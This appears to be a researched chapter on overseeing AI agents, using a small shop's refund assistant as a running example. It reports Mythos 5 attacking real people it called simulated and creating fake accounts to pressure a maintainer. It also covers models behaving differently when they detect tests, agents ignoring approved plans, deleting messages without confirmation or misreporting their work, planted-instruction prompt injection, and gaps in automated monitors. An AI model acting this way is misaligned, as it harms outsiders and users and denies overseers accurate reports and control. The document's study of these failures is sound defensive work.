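In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine such runs among the 43 that used the company's model Claude Mythos 5. In the worst of them, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), Mythos 5, which had described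 its human targets as simulated, submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident for AISI with simulated tools (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the challenge. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample, even though it generally said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Asking an assistant what it would do is therefore a poor substitute for watching what it does, since the shop's assistant could state the returns policy correctly and still pay refunds that break it.

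The researchers then placed eight models in 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. The models' awareness of being tested could have distorted these figures in either direction. A model that believes its targets are fake may do things it wouldn't do to real people, and so look more dangerous than it is. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. A model that realises it is being tested may instead behave unusually well. The newer Claude models, which attacked far less than Mythos 5, also recognised such tests more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from this recognition.

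Counting a model's remarks about being tested doesn't show how much it has noticed. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether it acts as intended) in only 2% of runs. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test in 45% of answers.

These were hacking challenges with safeguards off, so the 60% figure doesn't measure the risk from a mail assistant. The owner can still make her tests harder to recognise by using copies of old messages instead of invented ones from "Test Customer 1". Running the assistant alongside her on live mail leaves fewer clues, but an assistant that looks up last week's refund and finds no payment could still infer that its actions have no effect. If it misbehaves in a test and explains that the customer wasn't real, she shouldn't dismiss the result, because Mythos 5 gave the same explanation when its target was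 real.

### Gradual release and retesting

Releasing the assistant to a small share of real cases, which engineers call a canary release, avoids much of this problem because the customers and payments are real. The owner might let it handle one refund in ten and do the rest herself. She would choose its refunds at random, because easy ones alone would teach her little about how it handles harder ones. She would see how customers respond to its decisions and what it does when the live payment service fails.

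Letting an assistant handle one refund in ten is a slow way for a small shop to measure the error rate. A shop with 50 refunds a week would get five trials a week, so 300 trials would take 60 weeks. Even if the assistant got 2% of refunds wrong, there would be a 67% chance of seeing no error in the first four weeks. A retailer with 50,000 refunds a week could give the assistant 1% of them and have 500 trials in a week. The small shop benefits mainly by limiting the damage, since at a 2% error rate it could expect one wrong refund every ten weeks instead of one every week.

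The evidence also goes out of date when the supplier changes the model or the owner changes the instructions. Lonkar proposes a sequence of checks for agents that modify themselves, which would also suit other updates. Testers first run the old and new versions on the same fresh cases. They accept the new version only if it is better by a set margin on at least one main goal and not worse by more than a set margin on any ability they want to protect. It must also meet fixed requirements, such as limits on which tools it may use, however much it improves elsewhere. Testers try it on a small share of real cases only after it passes these checks.

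For the protected abilities, Lonkar compares each version with a fixed reference instead of the previous version. Otherwise, five updates that each made the assistant half a point less accurate on refunds could all pass, leaving it two and a half points less accurate.

Lonkar has not tried the scheme on a real agent, and it would need more cases than a small shop has. With the statistical bound he uses, and if the old and new versions score the same on average, the owner would need about 2,400 paired cases, or 48 weeks of refunds, to be 95% confident that the new version is no more than five percentage points worse. Less cautious methods need fewer cases when the two versions rarely disagree, but a few dozen refunds are still too few to reveal a small decline.

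She can more easily keep a file of messages that the assistant once got wrong and run them again after every update. This will often show whether an old mistake has come back, but it won't give her an error rate, because she chose the messages for their difficulty. If an update goes badly, she can return to the previous version, though Lonkar notes that this cannot reverse what the agent has already done outside the system. A cap on total refunds should therefore stay in place during the release, even if the earlier tests went well.

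## Previewing and revising a plan

Testing gives the shop's owner an estimate of how often the assistant goes wrong, while a plan preview lets her check the steps it proposes for one particular job. She can change the plan and must approve it before any work starts. Unlike a dry run, the preview doesn't compute the effect of each action, so a plan might include the step "refund the customers who returned a chipped mug" without listing the customers or the amounts.

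A plan preview takes less of the owner's time than approving each action, because one approval covers the whole job. If she reads a plan for 50 refunds in two minutes, it costs her $1 at the rate used earlier, compared with $12.50 for 50 checks of 30 seconds each. However, she sees only the rule that the assistant will follow, so she can catch a wrong rule that would affect all 50 customers but not a wrong amount for one of them.

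### How a plan preview works

Most of the research concerns programming, where coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have a "plan mode". Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *WAYPOINT*, studied how developers use it and built a more structured version. The process is similar across tools:

1. The agent investigates without changing anything. In Waypoint it may read files, run checks and ask the developer questions, but the plan is the only project file it may write.
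2. It writes a plan and shows it to the user.
3. The user comments on the plan, edits it or asks for a new version. This can repeat several times.
4. The user accepts the plan, and the agent starts work.

The shop's assistant would need access to the mail and order records while it investigates, but not to the payment service. Withholding the payment tool until the owner accepts the plan is safer than telling the assistant not to use it. Switching between planning and carrying out the plan can also go wrong. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an early design in which the main agent put itself into a restricted planning state and sometimes failed to leave it, so a person had to step in. The designers moved the planning to a separate agent, which hands its plan to the main one.

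Outside programming, *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, writes code and handles files. If a request is unclear, the prototype asks a question before it plans. It then lists the steps in ordinary language, and the user can edit them directly or change them by sending a message. It starts work only when the user presses a button or types "accept". A plan written as a computer program could express more complicated procedures, but Mozannar and colleagues chose plain sentences because more people can read and edit them.

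They give four reasons for users and agents to plan together. A plan can expose a misunderstanding before the agent spends minutes or hours on the wrong task. It lets users add what they know, such as which website officially sells a charger for their laptop. Some users are better than the agent at planning in their own field. Finally, someone who knows the plan may not have to watch the work so closely.

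Mozannar and colleagues used a language model to simulate a user of Magentic-UI and tested how much the user's knowledge helped. When the simulated user had extra information about each task, including a plan written by a person, the system's success rate on 162 test questions rose from 30.3% to 51.9%. Planning doesn't account for the whole gain, because the simulated user could also help during the work and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. In a separate study, 12 people used Magentic-UI to order a pizza, collect tuna recipes and compare aquarium prices. They often edited the plans to add personal preferences. Several found that the agent followed plans faithfully, but three were disappointed when it didn't incorporate their changes.

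*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) puts the plan in a shared document where a scientist and an agent can each carry out some of the steps. HULA, a system for software engineers, requires them to approve a plan that lists the files to change. Felder and colleagues report that engineers approved 82% of its plans in everyday use, but note that the approvals don't show how carefully anyone read the plans.

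### What a reviewable plan contains

A list of steps doesn't show which steps rest on guesses. One developer told Felder and colleagues about a plan that depended on a connection the company's network didn't allow. The restriction was documented deep in another team's wiki, where the agent hadn't looked. Another developer said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head".

Waypoint's plans therefore begin with their scope, meaning the expected result and what the job leaves out. They also list what the agent inspected and what it couldn't reach. A reader who knows about the other team's wiki can then see that it is missing.

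The agent states the basis for each important assumption: evidence in the project's files, a named outside source, a planned check, or only the agent's own assertion. If the files don't support an assumption, the agent must either link it to a planned check or describe what happens if it is false. After finishing the draft, the agent rereads it to find assumptions it used but didn't list.

For unusual or important decisions, the plan gives the agent's chosen approach, the reason for it and the alternatives it rejected. In the shop, if the agent decides to refund customers in store credit, the plan should also show the alternative of returning their money, because an owner who sees only the chosen option may not realise that she had a choice.

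Each part of the plan ends with yes-or-no checks. For checks that software can run, the plan specifies the test and the expected result. Some checks, such as whether a page looks right, only a person can judge. The plan marks these as the user's job, and the agent may not tick them off.

All this could make a plan too long to read. Waypoint keeps the scope, assumptions, decisions and checks visible, and collapses the detail that only the agent needs. It also treats an assumption as accepted unless the user rejects it. Felder and colleagues chose this default because many required confirmations could encourage people to click through without reading. The drawback is that overlooked assumptions also count as accepted.

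### Editing good plans and bad ones

Letting people edit a plan doesn't ensure that they improve it. For *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) recruited 248 people online to do six everyday tasks with an AI agent in a simulation. About half could edit the agent's plan before the work began, and the rest had to use it unchanged. In each half, some could correct or replace each action as the agent proposed it, while the agent ran automatically for the others. Each of the four resulting groups had 60 to 64 people.

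Three of the plans had flaws and three were correct. The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5 and asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. They counted an answer as calibrated if the participant trusted a plan that scored 5 or distrusted one that scored lower. The ranges below cover the groups' averages.

| Task | Original plan | Score when users could edit | Calibrated answers, all groups |
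|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 11–27% |
| Pay a credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 11–21% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 3–10% |
| Change an alarm | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 80–97% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 82–90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 75–85% |

Editing significantly improved only the currency plan. It made the repair plan and all three perfect plans worse, and had no significant effect on the credit card plan.

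The flaw in the currency plan was easy to miss. The user had asked to buy euros and also to sell dollars, and the plan put both under one main step. The software could turn each main step into only one action, so the agent bought the euros but never sold the dollars. To prevent this, participants had to split the step in two. Nobody got a correct result with the original plan, and only 10% to 13% did when they could edit it. In the repair plan, an unnecessary last step made the agent send the same repair request twice.

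Editing significantly changed the rate of correct results in only two tasks. It raised the rate by about 12 percentage points for the currency exchange and lowered it by about 13 for the alarm. If a share *q* of plans were flawed like the currency plan and the rest were correct like the alarm plan, editing would help on average only when

*q* × 11.5 > (1 − *q*) × 13.5,

which means that more than 54% of the plans would have to be flawed. Two tasks are too few to give a general threshold, but the calculation shows why an owner whose assistant usually plans well should change a step only when she can name what is wrong with it.

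Being involved didn't help people judge which plans to trust. In all four groups, about half of the answers were calibrated. Someone who trusted all six original plans without reading them would have scored half, since three were correct. One participant explained, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". Participants who could edit the plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and less confidence in the plans.

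Involving participants while the agent worked didn't help them calibrate their trust in the results either. It did help with the trip to Japan, where the plan was correct but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. About 23% of participants who could correct its actions got the right result, compared with about 5% of the others. Across all six tasks, however, the four groups' success rates didn't differ significantly, ranging from 47% to 56%.

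He and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so their success rates are weak evidence about today's agents. Their finding that people trust a plausible plan is less likely to be out of date, since better models write more plausible plans. The currency flaw was an unusually hard test because it depended on a software rule that participants had learned only in a tutorial. But the figures may understate the harm from editing, since the researchers excluded four people who each produced more than three low-quality plans. A shop owner who plans her own refunds would know more about the task than these participants did, and might edit better.

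### Skimmed plans

Professionals skim plans too. Before they built Waypoint, Felder and colleagues interviewed ten people who develop software, nine of them at large companies. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or approving them with little scrutiny. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could reverse the work or expected to inspect it later. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line.

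Skimming a plan is reasonable if someone inspects the result. But another of the ten barely reviewed finished code because they had already seen the plan. Felder and colleagues report that some of the 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) also reviewed less code because they assumed that the agent had followed the plan. A team that skims the plan because it will check the code, and then skims the code because it approved the plan, has not properly checked either.

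Felder and colleagues then compared Waypoint with the usual plan modes of Claude Code and Codex. Sixteen developers each planned two features for a bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and one without. The features were a recoverable trash folder and a way to arrange the bookmarks in a list. The developers stopped once they had accepted a plan. Agents then carried out all 32 plans without further help.

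| Measure | Waypoint | Usual plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Time to review and revise the plan | 18.0 minutes | 8.2 minutes |
| Developers' requests about tests or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Developers' requests about what the software should do | 15 | 7 |
| Developers' requests about the plan's layout | 7 | 12 |
| Readiness to let the agent carry out the plan (out of 5) | 3.88 | 3.38 |
| Accepted requests that the agent carried out | 31 of 33 | 11 of 18 |
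| Time for the agent to do the work | 21.7 minutes | 15.0 minutes |
| Cost of the agent's work | $4.15 | $3.29 |

The developers asked for 21 rounds of revision in each condition, so more rounds don't explain the extra time with Waypoint. With Waypoint, they made more requests per round, and more of those requests were about the software itself. They could also attach a comment to the sentence it was about, whereas in the usual plan mode they had to describe in the chat which part they meant. In 7 of the 32 sessions, the developer made no requests.

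Developers were more ready to authorise the Waypoint plans, and 15 of 16 felt that Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do. But their scores on a comprehension quiz did not differ significantly, so there was no measured gain in understanding to justify the greater readiness. The quiz could easily have missed a real improvement, because it had only three questions, two about the existing software and one about the plan. The difference in readiness was also fairly small (*p* = 0.035), and the researchers tested more than twenty questionnaire items separately, which makes a chance result more likely.

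Agents carried out 94% of the accepted requests from Waypoint plans and 61% of those from the usual plans. A request counted only if it was included in the accepted plan and concerned how the software should behave, be built or be tested. For example, one developer asked for the trash folder to show how many days remained before a bookmark disappeared, and the finished software did so.

The structured plan may not account for all of this difference. Waypoint also instructs the agent to run each check during the work and record the evidence. Six of the seven requests that agents ignored under the usual plan mode concerned planned tests, final checks or working in small stages, which such instructions would encourage. The two sets of requests also differed in size and content, and Felder and colleagues didn't test the difference in results statistically.

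Planning also did not affect the results of the researchers' own tests. All 32 planned versions passed, as did 16 versions that agents built without a plan. But the tests covered only part of the work. One version passed even though the agent had stopped early and left out the planned changes to the website and mobile app. Someone comparing that version with the plan would have noticed the omission at once.

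Ten extra minutes of review would cost the shop's owner about $5. That is too much for a single $14 refund, but it could be worthwhile for a new procedure that the assistant will apply to hundreds of customers. Similarly, 14 of the 16 developers said that Waypoint made them more confident about large or risky changes, while one preferred the quicker method for fixing a small bug.

### Why an accepted plan does not bind the agent

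HashiCorp's Terraform can carry out a saved plan exactly, because the plan is a list of precise changes that ordinary software applies. An AI agent's plan is text that the model reads, along with everything else in its context, before generating each action, so nothing forces the actions to match the plan.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, measured how closely agents follow plans in 21,120 attempts to fix software bugs. The standard plan had four stages: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix it and check the fix. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproducing test when a bug was easy. When the plan put that test after the fix, another model, Devstral-small, still tended to write it before. Liu and colleagues think models fall back on habits from their training, and that a plan loses influence as error messages and file contents pile up after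 it. Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models they tested.

These were small or older models, and the plans came from the researchers, not from users who had approved them. But users report the same problem. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 6,623 descriptions of agents failing their users from Reddit posts. In 11.5% of them, the agent departed from the expected course of the work, often from a plan it had shared with the user. One user complained of approving a plan, only for the agent to quietly do something else.

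Between January 2025 and June 2026, the wider group of complaints about agents not following instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% of all complaints. This may have happened because agents got better at following them, or because people complained more about other things. Since the figures are shares of complaints, they don't show how often agents depart from plans.

Some departures from a plan are improvements. In a few of Liu and colleagues' cases, a model following the plan wrote a faulty test and then kept trying to pass it. Without the plan, it skipped the test and fixed the bug. Overall, though, removing the standard plan lowered every model's success rate, and leaving out one of its steps could do more harm than removing the whole plan. If an owner insists that the assistant follow her plan exactly, it will also carry out any mistakes in the plan.

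The owner can enforce the limits that matter most and leave the rest of the plan flexible. Magentic-UI lets users list the websites that the agent may visit, and the agent needs explicit approval to visit any others. Similarly, when the owner accepts a plan to refund 12 named customers $14 each, her payment software could block refunds to anyone else and any total above $168. The assistant could still choose the order of the refunds and the wording of the emails.

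### Showing where the work departed from the plan

When the Magentic-UI agent finds that its plan no longer works, it writes a new one and asks the user to approve it. Some participants in the 12-person study wanted these changes to be easier to see. Others found it excessive to have to approve a revised plan after requesting the change themselves.

A sensible rule would let the shop's assistant refund customers in a different order as long as it notes the change in the record. The rule would require the assistant to stop and ask again before refunding someone who wasn't in the plan, or if it discovers that one of its assumptions is false. Felder and colleagues likewise recommend renewed approval when the scope, assumptions or evidence change.

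Liu and colleagues' measure of plan-following shows why a single score can't replace this judgement. It combines coverage (the share of planned steps that the agent carried out), order (the share it carried out in the right order) and fidelity, which falls when the agent adds kinds of work that weren't in the plan:

score = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3).

Suppose a plan has four steps: find the returns, check each amount, pay the refunds and email the customers. The assistant skips the check and also archives some messages, which wasn't in the plan. Coverage and order are both 3/4 and fidelity is 4/5, so the score is about 0.77. The score would be the same if the assistant had checked the amounts but skipped the emails, although that would be a much less serious departure from the plan.

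A useful record therefore goes through the plan item by item. Felder and colleagues suggest giving each commitment a permanent label, so that the user can trace it from her original comment to the finished work. Beside each label, the record should show evidence that the agent carried out the commitment, or note where it did something else. The record should also distinguish the agent's account from an independent check. In about 10% of the failures that Mittal and colleagues collected, the agent had misreported its actions, for instance by claiming work it hadn't done. They recommend grouping the agent's actions by goal instead of listing them in one long log, and showing evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots. For refunds, the best evidence is the payment log.

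### A plan with a hidden assumption

The shop has sold some chipped mugs, and 12 customers have sent theirs back. The owner asks the assistant to refund everyone who returned a chipped mug. It proposes this plan:

1. Find the orders in the returns log with the reason "chipped mug".
2. Refund each order to the customer's original payment method.
3. Email each customer to confirm the refund.
4. Send the owner a list of the refunds.

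The second step of the plan wrongly assumes that each customer returned the whole order. Each returned only the mug, which cost $14, while the orders cost $40 on average. The assistant would therefore pay out $480 when the shop owes $168. A busy owner would probably accept the plan because it is clear and its steps are in a sensible order.

With the assumption made visible, the same plan looks like this:

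- Scope: the 12 orders in the returns log with the reason "chipped mug". No replacements or discount codes.
- Sources: the returns log and the order records. The contents of the returned parcels are not recorded.
- Assumption: each customer returned the whole order. There is no evidence for this. If it is false, the refunds will be too high.
- Decision: refund the full orders, $480 in total. Rejected alternative: refund only the mugs, $168 in total.
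- Steps: find the orders, refund them, email the customers and send the owner a list.
- Check: the payment log shows 12 refunds to the original payment methods, adding up to $480.

The owner unpacked the parcels, so she knows the assumption is false. She rejects it, and the assistant changes the decision to $14 per customer and the expected total to $168.

The assistant can list only the assumptions it identifies. If it had missed this one, she might still have caught the mistake from the total, because she knows that 12 mugs don't cost $480. Any plan that involves spending money should therefore include the amount, even when the agent reports no uncertainty.

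## Approving single actions

An accepted plan doesn't settle every detail, so many designers add action prompts. An action prompt is a request to approve or refuse one action just before it runs, such as a $14 refund to one customer's card. For the chipped mugs, the shop's owner would answer 12 prompts, one for each refund.

The software has to wait for the owner's answer. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recalls a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her real inbox. Models can follow such instructions much more reliably. In *DelegationBench* (2026), they acted without the required approval in 2 of 600 cases, and in another 268 cases where the user refused an action, they never took it. At a rate of 2 in 600, an assistant that pays 50 refunds a week would pay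 one without approval about every six weeks. If the payment software holds each refund until the owner approves it, she doesn't need to rely on the model to ask.

### What a good prompt shows

Many approval prompts show only the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where that isn't enough. A user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent follows instructions planted in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks the user to approve sending report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary. To see the problem, the user has to know where the file's contents came from and remember her own restriction.

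Hossain and colleagues propose that a prompt should show four things:

1. The user's original instruction, word for word.
2. The exact action, including the tool, the recipient and the file or amount. These details should come from the software's own record, because the agent may describe its action inaccurately. If any of them change after approval, the software should check the action again.
3. The combined effect of this action and the earlier steps, in one statement.
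4. The evidence for that statement, which the user can open and check. If some evidence is missing, the prompt should make that clear.

Suppose the shop's assistant refunds a customer on Tuesday, receives no confirmation from the payment service and tries again on Wednesday. A plain prompt would ask "Refund $14 to Ana Ruiz?", and the owner would have no reason to refuse. A better one would show:

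- Your instruction: "Refund $14 to each customer who returned a chipped mug."
- Action: pay $14 to Ana Ruiz's original card for order 1182.
- Combined effect: two refunds for order 1182, $28 in total, for one returned mug.
- Evidence: Tuesday's entry in the payment log and one mug in the returns log. Missing: confirmation that Tuesday's payment arrived.

The third item describes the effect without calling it a mistake. Hossain and colleagues leave that judgement to the person.

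To write such a statement, the software has to track where information came from. Their monitor records each action, and a new file inherits the history of everything the agent used to make it. A file made from raw invoices stays linked to them even if the agent renames it. In tests, the monitor detected 107 of 120 forbidden actions. For violations that depended on earlier steps, it detected 69 of 80 when it compared actions with the user's own restriction, but only 30 when it didn't.

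### A comparison of four prompts

Hossain and colleagues tested these ideas on 80 unpaid volunteers, with 20 using each of four interfaces. Each volunteer made 12 decisions. The requests concerned email and calendars, shared documents, or purchasing, and half of them broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload score |
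|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| Exact details, the original instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| The same facts, organised by the four principles | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

The full design more than halved unsafe approvals compared with the plain prompt, but decisions took about twice as long. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two interfaces contained the same facts, so the difference between them measures the value of organising them. After statistical adjustment, better organisation reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it may have had no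 effect. It didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with either interface.

With the better prompts, people also refused legitimate requests slightly more often. If the same rates applied to the shop's 50 weekly refunds, replacing the plain prompt with the full design would stop one more wrong refund about every three weeks, but also about three more correct refunds every week. The owner sees one bad refund in fifty, so she has less reason to be suspicious than people who see a bad request half the time. She would probably refuse fewer correct refunds than this estimate, but she could also be less likely to notice the wrong one.

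All the summaries in this experiment were accurate. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could itself cause automation bias, and they recommend testing whether people would notice one.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from answering many similar prompts. Security researchers described a similar problem long before AI agents. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell, in which people tended to accept consent requests that looked like familiar boilerplate, and a 2012 study of Android phones, which found that few users paid attention to or understood the permissions they granted when installing an app. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), users click through more than 90% of one common type of browser security warning without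 reading it. But design also matters, since a large 2013 field study by Akhawe and Felt found that some browser warnings worked much better than others.

People who use coding agents describe the same habit. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But about 77% of survey respondents said they looked more closely at requests to change or delete files or to gain extra privileges.

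Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't always review its actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code doesn't replace reviewing the action.

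Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. In the same survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users might hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other types of action without close review. The survey can't show whether that habit makes people more careful or careful people adopt it.

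Records of real decisions are harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analysed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the earliest and latest tenths of their reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The reviewers may have paid less attention, but they may also have learned which code they could safely accept.

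The same uncertainty applies to Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. In the shop, 98% of the assistant's actions are correct, so a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of them.

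Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that users look at plans more critically, but they may also reject more plans because a plan can reveal a misunderstanding that no single command would show. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, and only 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

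Many users avoid the prompts. As of June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off its permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports of file damage in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), and uninformative prompts contributed to 31. Some reports were in both groups.

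### An experiment with 1,053 testers

To measure how well people review permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

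Only 143 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6%. The earlier calculation of when asking is worthwhile assumed this rate for the poor reviewer. An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped only 6 that the check allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, raising the automated check's catch rate by about half a percentage point.

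The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's catch rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. If the fastest clickers were also the most likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, that would explain part of the decline. Fatigue during the session can't explain why about 83% of the early dangerous commands got through. Some testers may have arrived with a habit of clicking "approve", and others may not have recognised the danger.

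The setting probably made the testers less careful than people are with their own work, because the projects weren't theirs and they had nothing to lose if a command deleted the files. The shop's owner would be spending her own money and would know her customers. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the automated check blocked in this experiment, so their false refusals can't be compared. It also sells the automated check. But more motivated reviewers would still have had to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as these testers did to match the check.

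People did much better in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, where they stopped 45% of unsafe requests even with the plainest prompt. Each person made only 12 decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe. Anthropic's testers had to find one dangerous command in a long series of ordinary ones, which is closer to how people use agents. The tasks and participants also differed, so we can't tell from these two studies how much of the gap comes from the rarity of unsafe requests.

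Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from users who had agreed to share their data. An AI model rated how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check.

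This comparison draws on real work, but users chose their own settings and may have used different settings for different tasks. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged the two kinds of session for different reasons, the difference in rates across all sessions could be larger or smaller than it is here.

### How the automated check works

In Anthropic's auto mode, a second AI model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. As Anthropic described it in March, routine actions such as reading a file skip the review. For other actions, a quick first stage gives a yes-or-no answer, leaning towards no. If the answer is no, a slower second stage reasons about the action before deciding.

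The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files that the agent has read, where an attacker might plant instructions. If the reviewing model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

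Hiding this information limits which mistakes the reviewer can catch. In the shop, a reviewer of this kind could compare a refund with the owner's instruction and block a payment to someone she never mentioned. But it wouldn't have access to the returns log that the assistant had read, so it might not detect that a customer had returned only one mug from a $40 order.

Anthropic tested the March version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees and on 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded what the user wanted. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions. It missed 17% of the unwanted ones, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a user's request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't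 authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

### The dispute over replacing prompts

Anthropic argues that an automated check only has to do better than users who approve almost everything, and in the company's studies it did. Auto mode also lets agents work for hours without waiting for a person's approval. On 14 August, Anthropic began making it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the built-in starting mode. In October, the company announced the same default for most Claude apps. Anthropic's published evidence comes from coding, so it doesn't show how well the check would handle a shop's mail.

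Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business depends on. It was more cautious in March, when it said auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that approval fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts. He objects that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. He worries less about accidents than about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads. For example, the instructions for a software package might include a step to download extra files before running its tests. The step looks routine, but the download contains a program that steals data. Willison doesn't see how any version of auto mode could prevent this.

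Outside tests of auto mode have given mixed results. No planted instructions succeeded against it in an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, but *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier version let through most actions that went beyond what users had authorised. Willison wants more independent confirmation and, in the meantime, prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. In the shop, a payment account that can only return money to a customer's original card would limit the damage from a mistake by the owner, the assistant or the automated check.

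Wang and colleagues argue more broadly for keeping people involved, because an instruction rarely contains everything a reviewer needs to know. Even a perfect model couldn't tell whether an action crossed a limit the user never mentioned. A reviewing model can also be attacked, possibly by the same methods that fooled the agent. A direct rule, such as permission to read only one folder, leaves less to interpretation, and ordinary software can enforce it.

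The errors Anthropic found in March support the point about instructions, because the check often misjudged what the user had agreed to. The shop has the same problem if the owner never wrote down that the parcels contained only mugs. But Wang and colleagues' argument is stronger for rules than for prompts. An owner who clicks "approve" without reading hasn't really expressed an intention, even though the log records her consent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe current forms of human participation as "broken".

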